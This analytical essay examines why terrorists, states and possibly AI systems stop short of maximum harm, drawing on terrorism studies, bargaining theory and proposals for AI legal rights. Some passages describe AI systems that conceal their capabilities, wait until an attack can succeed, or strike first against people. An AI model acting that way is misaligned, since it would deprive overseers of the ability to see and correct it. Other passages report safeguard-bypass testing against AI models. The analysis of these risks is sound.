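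Strong optimization would not by itself show that a system seeks power. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources, continued operation and freedom of action could help an AI achieve many different goals, but they argue that whether a particular system pursues these advantages depends on its objective and the constraints it operates under.

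## Why most human attackers stop short of the most harm they could do

Premise 2 concerns an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible, which few human attackers want. Many show motivational restraint, meaning that they choose a less harmful outcome than the worst one in their feasible set (the outcomes they could bring about). Inability is different because it removes outcomes from that set.

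A death toll alone does not show whether attackers were unable to kill more people or chose not to. Suppose two groups each kill 50 people, one because its bomb cannot kill more and the other because it does not want to. If both acquire a weapon that could kill 5,000, only the first group's death toll will rise.

The best evidence of restraint is harm that attackers could have done but did not. In *The New Age of Terrorism*, the terrorism analyst Brian Michael Jenkins gives the example of groups that had owned surface-to-air missiles for years without using them on commercial aircraft outside conflict zones. The example is imperfect, because attackers fired two such missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa in 2002 and missed.

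### Many people watching, few people dead

In 1975 Jenkins, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, considered whether terrorists would ever use nuclear weapons. He concluded that they wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", as the journalist Judith Miller recounts in *Catastrophe Update*. He reasoned in *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975) that terrorists' power lies in spreading fear and so gaining publicity, and that almost any act labelled "nuclear" would do both. He therefore considered hoaxes and minor incidents more plausible than a nuclear explosion in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976). In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977), he found no evidence that terrorist groups had even tried to acquire nuclear material.

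Jenkins (1979), in *The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism*, could list only a few attacks with large death tolls. They included 88 deaths on a TWA airliner in 1974, 73 on a Cuban one in 1976, 121 in a Beirut apartment building in 1978, and over 400 in a theatre fire in Iran the same year. The Beirut explosion may have been an accident, and nobody claimed the fire. Jenkins argued that technical difficulty could not fully explain why such attacks were so rare. A group that kills large numbers of people risks disgusting the public, losing the people it claims to represent and provoking a crackdown that the public supports. Members who think the killing unwise may also betray the group.

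A threat to kill thousands is also hard to use in bargaining. It is out of proportion if the group wants a few prisoners freed, and no government will agree to a demand that it abolish itself. If the group wants a change of policy, it cannot enforce the government's promise after surrendering its bomb.

Jenkins added that the groups with the resources, expertise and organisation for a very large attack were also the most likely to make these political calculations. If so, capability and restraint have tended to go together, and the record contains little evidence about people who are capable but unrestrained.

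About thirty years after coining the maxim, Jenkins revised it to say that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. Long, brutal conflicts had weakened restraint, the more squeamish members had dropped out, and groups needed to kill more people to make headlines. Ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had replaced political agendas. Some restraint remained, and even jihadists who seemed ready to murder millions argued about whether beheadings were counterproductive.

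Jenkins also pointed out that the deadliest attacks had killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001. The progression is less regular than this suggests, since his own earlier list includes two events from the 1970s with more than 100 deaths. The toll of 2001 is also weak evidence of a change in motive, because Clauset and Woodard found that the New York attack was not a statistical outlier. The account of why members' attitudes changed is more persuasive than the trend in tolls. Jenkins remained sceptical about nuclear terrorism, and in *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* he argued against Lauder that the threat was overblown.

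### How well each reason holds up

Attackers do lose supporters. After Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, bombed hotels in Jordan, thousands of people protested in Amman and Zarqawi had to apologise, according to openDemocracy. The prospect of such a backlash did not prevent the bombings, so restraint depends on whether attackers foresee it.

The prospect of retaliation can deter attackers or encourage them. Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, describes rebels who attack civilians to provoke indiscriminate reprisals, which then drive more civilians to the rebels' side.

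Moral limits are harder to measure. Jenkins mentions terrorists' sense of morality and their self-image, but a group that spares civilians on principle behaves much like one that spares them to keep its supporters. The two groups would behave differently only if killing civilians no longer hurt them politically.

Attackers also prefer familiar weapons. Jenkins reports that when analysts plan imaginary attacks from the terrorists' side, some operations turn out to be less attractive or harder than they looked, and that real groups keep returning to common methods such as vehicle attacks. This preference may explain why the 2007 terrorism study includes only 19 chemical and biological attacks. It does not always reflect restraint, since a group that wants the highest possible toll may still choose a bomb it trusts over a weapon it does not understand. AI could weaken the preference by making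 unfamiliar weapons easier to understand, without making a group any less afraid of losing its supporters.

### Whether killing civilians wins concessions

Groups with political goals have less reason to kill more civilians if doing so rarely achieves those goals. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, the political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001, and compared their 42 policy objectives with the outcomes. The groups achieved only three objectives, or 7%, even though Abrahms counted partial successes in full and credited every success to terrorism. All three were among the eight territorial objectives, and none of the 22 attempts to transform or destroy a society succeeded.

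Groups that attacked civilians more often than military or diplomatic targets achieved none of their objectives. Abrahms argues that they failed because, when a group kills civilians, the government infers that the group wants to destroy the whole society, whatever its stated demands, and sees no point in making concessions.

The comparison rests on only three successes, two by Hezbollah in Lebanon and one by the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, so the result on targets depends on just two groups. The list also leaves out any group that won and disbanded before 2001, which makes terrorism look less effective than it may have been. Abrahms in turn criticises the political scientist Robert Pape, who credited about half of eleven suicide campaigns with significant policy changes. Ten of the eleven targeted the same three countries, and Pape counted limited gains, such as the release of one Hamas leader,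 as victories.

Thomas reached a different conclusion using monthly data on African civil wars from 1989 to 2010. Rebel groups that carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to take part in negotiations and received more concessions. Thomas counts an invitation to negotiate as a gain in itself, and 36 of the 106 groups had explicitly demanded one. Both can be right, because Abrahms asks whether groups achieved their main objectives, and rebels may win talks and small concessions through terrorism even if they lose the war.

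Thomas's argument is about frequent, targeted attacks that show a government cannot protect its supporters. Thomas accepts that indiscriminate attacks can backfire. On this account, rebels have a reason to attack often but not to make any single attack as deadly as possible.

*Too Much of a Bad Thing?* (2013) covers more than a hundred African insurgencies since the Cold War, according to Good Authority's *Debating the benefits of rebel brutality*. It found that killing more civilians made a negotiated settlement more likely up to about 400 deaths a month and less likely beyond that, as The Dish's *Does Rebel Brutality Work?* (2014) reports. That threshold is high, since a group killing at that rate kills more people in a year than died in the 2001 attack on New York. The study's explanation for the decline is that rebels who expect to win may turn down a compromise, so fewer settlements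 need not mean that the killing has hurt their cause.

In *Does Terrorism Pay?* (2016), Abrahms and Gottfried reviewed the methods of earlier studies and again found no evidence that terrorism helps. Killing civilians or captives significantly lowered the chance of a successful bargain, according to a passage quoted in FDD's *Does terrorism work?* (2013). Governments were more willing to deal with hostage-takers who wanted money or the release of prisoners than with those who made political demands.

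If Abrahms is right, it is puzzling that groups keep attacking civilians. They may misjudge what works, or they may not be pursuing political goals very seriously. Gwern takes the second view in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* and argues that the picture of terrorists as efficient political strategists is false in almost every respect. Some tolls would then be low because the attackers weren't interested in optimizing, rather than because they decided to hold back. Either way, the record contains few attackers who tried hard to maximize deaths, as premise 3 requires.

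### Groups that want everyone dead

All these political reasons apply only if the attacker wants something from the survivors. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, consider attackers who do not. They define existential terrorism as action by a non-state group or individual that might, intentionally or not, cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. They find three kinds of ideology that could motivate it.

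Some groups believe that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to start an apocalyptic war, and its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Most believers in an apocalypse are content to wait for it, and this danger comes only from those who think they must cause it themselves.

Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of enlightened revolutionaries. Its aim ruled out any method that would leave the planet uninhabitable. Others, such as Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted only to destroy industrial civilisation.

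The last ideology is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters above all. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this could justify a "benevolent world-exploder" who ended all suffering by ending all life. Smart meant this as an objection, and Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the view.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also distinguish three routes to such a disaster, and rate its overall likelihood as extremely low in the near to medium term. First, an attacker could cause it directly, most plausibly with an engineered disease, or indirectly by provoking states into a nuclear war. Either would require extraordinary technical or political skill. Second, an attacker could sabotage an effort to prevent some other disaster, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. That might take only modest skill, but would matter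 only if an asteroid were approaching and there was no time for a second mission. Third, an attack with ordinary aims could distract or weaken governments so badly that they failed to deal with a separate threat.

They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. They are reassured that such an attack would currently be much harder for one person than for a group. The members of a group would all have to share this motive, and few ideologies could persuade several people to help kill everyone, so the need for accomplices restrains even people who have no qualms about it.

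### Attackers who would wait

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, argues that the most dangerous attackers may be missing from the casualty record.

1. Attacks by small groups have killed few people compared with other disasters. The deadliest, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000, and the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five.
2. Technology, including AI, is reducing the knowledge, talent and resources that it takes to cause a global pandemic.
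3. Some people believe that the world would be better without humans, for example because they care about animals or want to end suffering.
4. These people gain nothing from a small attack, which would add to the suffering without bringing them closer to their goal.
5. Therefore they will not appear in the record until killing everyone looks feasible, and then a new kind of attacker will emerge.

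Premise 4 makes the argument more than a claim about better weapons. Suppose a person values success at V and counts a failed attempt as a loss of C. If p is the chance of success, attacking is worthwhile to that person only when pV exceeds (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (V + C)

If success would benefit a would-be attacker nine times as much as failure would hurt them, they do nothing while their chance of success is below 10% and may attack once it is higher. The profit-seeker in Nagaraj and Lee's model also has a threshold, attacking only when enough firms share a system. Neither leaves any attacks in the record below their threshold, so a curve fitted to past tolls could not show in advance that they might start.

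The danger from such people depends on how many there are and how competent they are. If one person in a million wants humanity gone, there are 8,000 of them. If one in a hundred of those would act, 80 remain. If one in a thousand of those 80 has the necessary skill, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.08. If AI raised the skilled share to one in ten, the expected number would be 8. These fractions are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the expected number of capable attackers rises in direct proportion to the skilled share.

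The calculation also assumes that skill and motive are unrelated. Kaufman thinks these views are disproportionately common among serious, engineering-minded people, some of whom could work carefully in secret for years. Jenkins's observation about capable groups suggests the opposite, though it concerns organisations with political aims. Neither claim comes with data on the people who hold these views.

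The historical record contains a little evidence about premise 4. Aum Shinrikyo and Kaczynski both had vast ambitions but carried out small attacks. For Aum, a limited attack could be a step towards a larger war. Premise 4 therefore holds only for people who see no value in intermediate steps.

People also misjudge their chances, so some would act before they were ready. Suppose 1,000 people were willing to act, and each had a 1% chance per decade of trying too early. There would be about ten premature attempts every decade, or 50 in half a century. Far fewer cases are known, RISE and Aum among them. Some attempts may have gone unnoticed, but the small number is evidence against a large hidden population of careless would-be killers. It is much weaker evidence against a population of careful ones, whom Kaufman worries about most.

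If attackers tried to kill everyone and failed, they could still kill more people than any past attack has. Their death tolls therefore need not follow the everyone-or-no-one pattern that Dickens expects from superintelligent AI.

### A person with an AI assistant

AI may strengthen the restraint of a group that fears losing its supporters, if it gives the group an accurate account of how often attacks on civilians have failed. The danger comes from people who lack both restraint and skill, because AI can give them capabilities that used to require a large, politically minded organisation.

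AI could also replace accomplices, whom a plotter has to persuade and who might give the plot away. Risk Management Solutions estimates that a ten-person plot has a 5% chance of escaping notice. If each participant is equally and independently likely to give the plot away, that chance rises to 74% for a plot with one participant.

Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can hinder an attacker somewhat as a human accomplice's scruples would. But trained refusals are not very dependable alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested a model on 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get round its safeguards. The model's trained refusals stopped only 14% of them. Adding separate filters that check the requests and answers raised this to more than 95%.

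The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined. But newer systems took much more work. Testers needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get past a later version of Anthropic's filters. Nobody got the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

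These results are encouraging for models that a company runs on its own computers. They do not carry over to models that anyone can download, because a user can remove the filters and train away the refusals. An attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model that will help, so the strength of this restraint depends on the least protected model that is capable enough.

### An AI with aims of its own

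An AI that aimed at harm would have no constituents to lose and no need for publicity. It might still hold back for a time, because a small attack would alert people who could shut it down. Kaufman's argument would then apply, and a long harmless record would be poor evidence of good intentions. Weaker systems with the same aim would probably misjudge their chances, act too early and fail. That would give people some warning, unless the systems became good at judging their chances before they became able to do serious damage.

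An optimizer that is indifferent to people has no wish to kill them, so whether it holds back depends on what it needs. Kallenborn and Ackerman repeat the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even a superintelligent AI built to calculate digits of pi might seek unlimited resources and remove people as possible threats. But while people run the power stations and make the computer chips, killing them would set back the AI's work. It may also need them to cooperate, or not to notice what it is doing.

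An AI's need for people restrains it much as a terrorist group's need for supporters restrains the group, but only until the AI can manage without people. An AI that depended on a few thousand engineers would have a reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily anyone else. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons would not be enough to protect everyone else, because a plan with some other purpose can kill people without anyone requesting a weapon.

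## How wars end before they reach their maximum

A government at war usually wants something the enemy can give it, such as a province or a change of policy. It can stop once the enemy gives enough, and most wars end with nearly everyone on both sides still alive. Even a ruler with powerful weapons and no scruples has a reason to settle, because fighting harms the winner too.

### The bargain that beats fighting

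James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) models war as a costly lottery. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war. The range of acceptable deals is 20 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs.

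The model assumes that neither side values the fighting itself. Suppose instead that A gains 30 from killing B's people. War is then worth 80 to A, but B will still concede at most 70, so no deal is better than war for both. An optimizing adversary, which wants as much harm as possible, therefore has no reason to settle. An indifferent optimizer still has a reason to settle if it would lose something in the war that it could use for its own goal.

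### Why states fight anyway

If a deal better than fighting always exists, wars between rational states need explaining. Fearon considers three explanations: private information, unenforceable promises, and indivisible stakes.

Each side knows things about its own army and resolve that the other does not. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 75%, while B puts A's chance at 50%. To avoid the losses of war, A would accept as little as 65% of what is in dispute, but B would concede at most 60%. Talking might close the gap, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither believes the other. Sometimes a side also has to hide its strength in order to use it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew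 more about its own reformed army. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had announced its chances, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

A deal can also fail because one side will later be strong enough to break it. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize of 100 now and another of 100 later, the winner of a war now takes both, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A's chance of winning is 30% now but will be 90% later. By fighting now, B can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If B waits, it can get at most the 100 from the first prize, because A will then keep all of the second. Fighting for the second prize would be worth only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to B. Both sides would be better off if B took the first prize and 35 of the second, but B attacks because nobody can make A hand over the 35 later. If A's chance were going to rise only to 50%, B could get up to 140 by waiting,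 and peace would hold.

A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. If A wins 75% of the wars it starts but only 45% of those B starts, A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 65, and B only if A gets no more than 55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly does not help them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate later.

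Fearon finds indivisible stakes a less convincing explanation for war. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share, but states can usually compensate the loser with money or with concessions on another issue. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska. Rivals can also use lotteries, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts.

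### How fighting produces a settlement

Battle results are better evidence of a side's strength than its claims are, because they are harder to fake. In the example where A and B disagree about A's chances, the gap of 25 percentage points is too large for a deal, because the two sides would lose only 20 in total by fighting. If a few battles bring A's estimate to 68% and B's to 52%, A will accept as little as 58 and B will concede up to 62, so the war can end. Harrison Wagner's *Bargaining and War* (2000) and Branislav Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) develop this account, in which a war can end long before either side runs out of soldiers.

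The war between Russia and Japan ended in 1905 while both sides still had large armies in the field. Russia's defeats at Mukden and Tsushima that year showed how strong Japan was, but by then Japan was running short of money. It dropped its demand for an indemnity and accepted freedom to act in Korea, Russia's lease in southern Manchuria and half of Sakhalin.

Leaders do not always learn this readily. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in an international crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances because the other side stood firm. Leaders may also have personal reasons to fight on. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that some rulers expect exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat. A larger defeat would leave them little worse off, so they may gamble on victory when settling would be better for their country.

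### The Paraguayan War

Battles do less to solve a commitment problem, because they may show who is stronger but not whether the enemy will keep its word after recovering. One side can remove that doubt by fighting until the enemy can no longer break a promise. Alex Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) traces the longest and deadliest wars to commitment problems, and the Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870 is one of its cases.

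Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, saw Brazil's intervention in Uruguay as a threat to the regional balance of power, and attacked first Brazil and then Argentina. In May 1865 those two countries and Uruguay signed a treaty promising not to make a separate peace or lay down their arms until they had overthrown López's government. López met the Argentine president in September 1866 to discuss peace, but would not give up power. The allies occupied the capital, Asunción, in January 1869. López fought on with an army that included many boys and old men, until Brazilian troops killed him in March 1870.

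Historians disagree about how many Paraguayans died in the war. Vera Blinn Reber (1988) estimated that the country lost between 8.7% and 18.5% of its population. Thomas Whigham and Barbara Potthast (1999) used a census taken just after the war to estimate a loss of 60% to 69%, from 420,000–450,000 people to about 141,000–166,000. The dispute is partly about Paraguay's prewar population, for which there is no reliable count. Hunger and disease killed many more people than battle did.

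Even by the higher estimate, about a third of the population survived. The allies wanted to remove a government and gain territory, and they stopped fighting when they had done so. Paraguay's small population also limited the number of deaths. Losing about 250,000 to 310,000 people devastated the country, but that is less than 1% of the toll of the Second World War.

### Settlement and the heavy tail

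Most wars can end in a settlement and still have a heavy tail of deaths. Suppose that at each stage a war has a chance q of ending, and that otherwise its death toll grows by a factor of r. The chance that it lasts through n stages is (1 − q)^n, and by then the toll is r^n times as large. Deaths therefore follow a power law with a tail exponent of

a = −ln(1 − q) / ln r

If half of the wars that reach each stage settle there and the rest triple in size, a is 0.63, close to the measured values for wars. About one war in a thousand gets through ten stages, and it kills 59,000 times as many people as one that ends before the first tripling. If four in five settled at each stage, a would be 1.46, about the same as for terrorist attacks.

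A higher chance of settlement makes very large wars rarer but does not set a maximum size. There is a maximum only if settlement becomes certain at some size or no one is left to kill. The de-escalation that Clauset, Walter and colleagues found in very large civil wars would correspond to a chance of settlement that rises with a war's size.

Lars-Erik Cederman's *Modeling the Size of Wars* (2003) obtained a power law from a more detailed simulation, in which states fight their neighbours on a grid and one conflict can set off others. Braumoeller's account of escalation also has no built-in stopping point.

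### Why bargaining with AI might fail

When people use AI as a weapon against other people, the usual reasons to settle still apply, although each side may know less about what the other can do. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a war between humanity and AI systems with their own goals, and argues that bargaining is especially likely to fail in that case.

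People and AIs would find it hard to agree on who would win a war, because scores on AI tests do not translate into a chance of victory and there are no earlier wars between them to learn from. Goldstein also expects some people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and so to treat human victory as certain. In Fearon's model, a side that is certain of winning a prize of 100 at a cost of 10 will not accept less than 90.

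Power could also shift quickly. AI systems gain abilities as developers use more computing power and data, sometimes suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves. People would then have a reason to attack while they still could, like B in the example with two prizes, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. Some compromises would themselves shift power. For example, an AI would become weaker by accepting an off-switch and stronger by winning the right to improve itself. Gradual changes leave more room for bargaining, which is one reason Goldstein proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

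Goldstein's third concern is that a war might be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. A side therefore gains from holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have limited wars by recognising obvious boundaries, such as a shoreline or the distinction between conventional and nuclear weapons. AIs may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing theirs, and AIs' data centres may be inside human cities. In the escalation model, fewer wars would settle at each stage, so the tail would be heavier.

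*A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that people cannot, though it is about AIs bargaining with each other. This ability would make both their promises and their threats more credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship as well as cooperation.

### Small contracts instead of a peace treaty

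Goldstein also co-wrote one of the main arguments that peace is possible, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). The paper starts from a game in which people and AIs can attack or ignore each other. Attacks by people include shutting down or retraining an AI, and attacks by AIs include any strategy that stops people from pursuing their own goals.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore people |
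|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | people 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **People ignore AIs** | people 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening to punish AIs would not deter them, because they already expect people to shut them down. A treaty not to attack would not help either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

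Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then agree to invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce a contract of this size, and both parties gain from it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring each side more than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack. Repetition did not stop Fearon's gunslingers from attacking, because each still gained most by killing the other. With trade, each side gains more by keeping the other as a partner. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, however, so cooperation still depends on each side expecting the other to cooperate.

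This reasoning fails if both sides know when trade will end. In the last round, attacking a cooperating partner yields 5,000 and trading yields 3, so both attack and get 1,000 each. In the round before, trading would yield only 3 plus that 1,000, so both attack then instead. The same logic applies to every earlier round, so they attack at the start. If the end is uncertain, continued trade is worth more than 5,000 only if each trade has less than a 0.06% chance of being the last. The payoffs are illustrative, but the example shows that peace depends on how long each side expects the other to remain useful.

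Salib and Goldstein think people could remain useful for a long time. Even an AI that was better at everything might have more valuable uses for its limited computing power than maintaining server farms, and could pay people to maintain them instead. They would not give AIs rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because these rights could shift power too far. They also accept that an AI with unlimited power would have no reason to cooperate.

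A related argument assumes that there are many AIs and that none dominates the rest. *The case for AI property rights* holds that AIs protected by property law would have a reason not to take people's property, because their own might later be taken. An AI that could earn what it wanted by lawful trade would also avoid the risk of fighting all the others. But AIs that were jointly strong enough could agree to divide human property among themselves and respect each other's. Bargaining theory predicts a deal among parties that can hurt each other, and such a deal may leave out anyone who is unable to hurt them.

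Other proposals differ on what legal status should require. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and of the computing resources they need. It also raises the objection that an AI could use its rights to secretly prepare a takeover. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes the capacity to keep promises a condition of legal identity. This would help only if people could distinguish an AI that will keep its promises from one that will break them once it is strong enough.

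### When people have nothing left to withhold

An agreement can be peaceful and still go badly for the weaker side. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when an AI that does not care about people would leave them at least as well off as they were before AI. In the model, this is possible only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ

where x is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before, 1 − θ is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human help, and γ is the further fraction that people could destroy if bargaining failed. Suppose people need 20% of resources. If the AI would lose half its output without them, it can afford to leave them that share. If it would lose only 10%, and people could destroy another 5%, it would do better to refuse.

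This condition does not include the AI's capability, so an AI a thousand times as productive still has a reason to trade if half its output depends on people. But Mohseni expects more capable AIs to need less human help and to lose a smaller fraction of their output to a given amount of damage. Legal rights would not change this, because the gains from trade disappear when the AI no longer depends on people. Any promise to protect people afterwards would have to become binding while they could still halt the AI's development. An AI would also have a reason to hide its abilities if it expected people to halt it once they knew how capable it was, whether or not it cared about them.

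AI could leave people worse off without killing them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, favours giving AIs legal autonomy while admitting that it looks risky. Mohseni credits Barnett with the argument that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, and agrees that people lose nothing if the AI can get what it wants without taking what they have. An AI with unlimited goals, however, would outbid them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni compares this to horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half, without any war against them, once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

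The bargaining model leads to a similar result. If A has a 99% chance of winning and expects war losses of only 0.5, it will not settle for less than 98.5 of the 100. If A is certain to win without losses, it will settle only for all 100. A settlement limits deaths only if it leaves the weaker side enough to live on.

### How much power each argument assumes

Goldstein's argument for expecting war and his argument with Salib for expecting peace both concern AIs with roughly human-level power. They differ mainly over whether that power is growing too fast for promises to hold, and whether trade is worth more than what an attacker could seize. Anyone who expects compromise to last has to assume either that no AI or coalition of AIs can defeat humanity without heavy losses, or that AIs able to do so will still need people.

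The claim that AI would not need to bargain requires a much larger gap. The AI would have to win while losing almost nothing, even against people willing to destroy power stations and chip factories rather than surrender them, and then run what was left without human help. An AI that could win but would lose a lot in doing so, or would still need people afterwards, would have reasons to settle. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring both what AI systems can do and how much of the labour, chips and electricity they use still depends on people.

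## How defenders adapt and cut off the tail of attacks

An attacker who will not hold back and has no reason to settle may still face defenders who learn. An attack reveals its method, defenders respond, and the same method then does less harm. Suppose a method kills D people the first time, and each repetition kills only a fraction r as many as the time before. However often attackers repeat it, the total toll stays below

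D / (1 − r)

If D is 1,000 and r is one tenth, the limit is about 1,111. The repetitions together kill at most 111 people, but learning does not reduce the first 1,000 deaths.

### Hijackings before and after 11 September 2001

Before 2001, American airlines trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers, who usually wanted money, the release of prisoners or a flight to another country. The 11 September hijackers exploited this. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03 and the Pentagon at 9:37. United Airlines Flight 93 took off late, at 8:42, and four hijackers seized it at 9:28. Passengers and crew learned about the World Trade Center by phoning people on the ground. At 9:57, 71 minutes after the first impact, they attacked the hijackers, who crashed the aircraft six minutes later into a Pennsylvania field about 20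 minutes' flying time from Washington. The crash killed all 40 passengers and crew and nobody on the ground.

So the method began to fail within little more than an hour, before any government had changed a rule. US regulators then required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors by April 2003, and passengers kept resisting, helping to overpower a man with a bomb in his shoe in 2001 and another with a bomb in his underwear in 2009. Nobody has flown a hijacked airliner into a building since 2001. That is weak evidence by itself, because nobody had done it before 2001 either, but the change in passengers' behaviour is easy to see.

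The new doors also created a danger. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the plane, with 150 people aboard, into a mountain.

Defenders' adaptation complicates forecasts like Clauset and Woodard's, which estimate the chance of another attack as deadly as September 11 by assuming that future death tolls will follow the same distribution as past ones. If the largest tolls mostly come from the first use of a method, the chance of another such attack depends on how many untried methods remain.

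### Attackers who switch methods

US airports began to screen all passengers in January 1973. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) counts 27 hijackings in 1972 and one in 1973. It estimates that without screening there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place. On those figures, screening prevented about 79% to 86% of hijackings.

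Some attackers responded to new defences by switching methods. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Stronger defences at US embassies led to more assassinations elsewhere.

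Whether such a switch saves lives depends on how many people each attack kills as well as on the number of attacks. Most hijackings of that period killed nobody, while a successful assassination always kills someone, so deaths could rise even as attacks became rarer. But a switch can also shrink the extreme tail. If an attacker gives up a method that could kill thousands for one that could kill dozens, the worst case becomes much smaller, even if attacks are just as frequent.

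### Merging and breaking up

Some researchers think the contest between attackers and defenders explains the shape of the tail. Johnson, Spagat and colleagues, in *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism*, model an insurgency as many separate units. A unit's strength s is the number of people it typically kills or injures in an attack, and the units' strengths add up to a fixed total N.

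1. Pick a unit at random, with a probability proportional to its strength.
2. With probability ν, break it up into s units of strength 1.
3. Otherwise, pick another unit in the same way and merge the two.

All units are equally likely to attack, so the sizes of attacks have the same distribution as the strengths of units.

Let p_s be the share of the total strength that belongs to units of strength s. Eventually, units of each strength form as fast as they disappear. For s of 2 or more, this balance requires

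p_s = c × (p_1 p_(s−1) + p_2 p_(s−2) + … + p_(s−1) p_1)

where c = (1 − ν)/(2 − ν). Each term in the bracket is one way to build a unit of strength s from two smaller ones. If break-ups are rare, c and p_1 are both close to 1/2, so p_2 is 1/8 and p_3 is 1/16.

To find the pattern for large s, combine all the shares into one function, P(y) = p_1 y + p_2 y² + p_3 y³ and so on. The balance then becomes a quadratic equation, P = p_1 y + cP². With c and p_1 equal to 1/2, its solution is

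P = 1 − √(1 − y)

Expanding the square root in powers of y gives coefficients that fall as s^(−3/2). Each coefficient is the share of total strength held by units of size s, so dividing by s gives the number of those units, which falls as s^(−5/2). The density exponent is therefore 2.5 and the tail exponent is 1.5. This tail exponent is about the same as for attacks within modern wars and close to the 1.4 for terrorism.

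Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, relaxed the rules by letting two cells of sizes k and l merge at a rate proportional to (kl)^a and letting the break-up rate depend on size in any way. The density exponent is then a + 3/2, regardless of how cells break up. It equals 5/2 when a is 1, the case where the chance of a merger is proportional to the number of possible contacts between the two cells' members. Clauset and Wiegel infer that breaking up cells may not make attacks less severe in the long run unless governments also do something else, such as reducing the number of potential recruits.

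However, the rate of break-up determines where the power law ends. The full formula of Johnson and colleagues contains a second factor that makes units much rarer once their strength passes roughly 4/ν². This cutoff is about 400 if one step in ten is a break-up, and about 40,000 if one step in a hundred is, unless N is smaller than that. Defenders who break up units a tenth as often therefore face attacks up to a hundred times as large.

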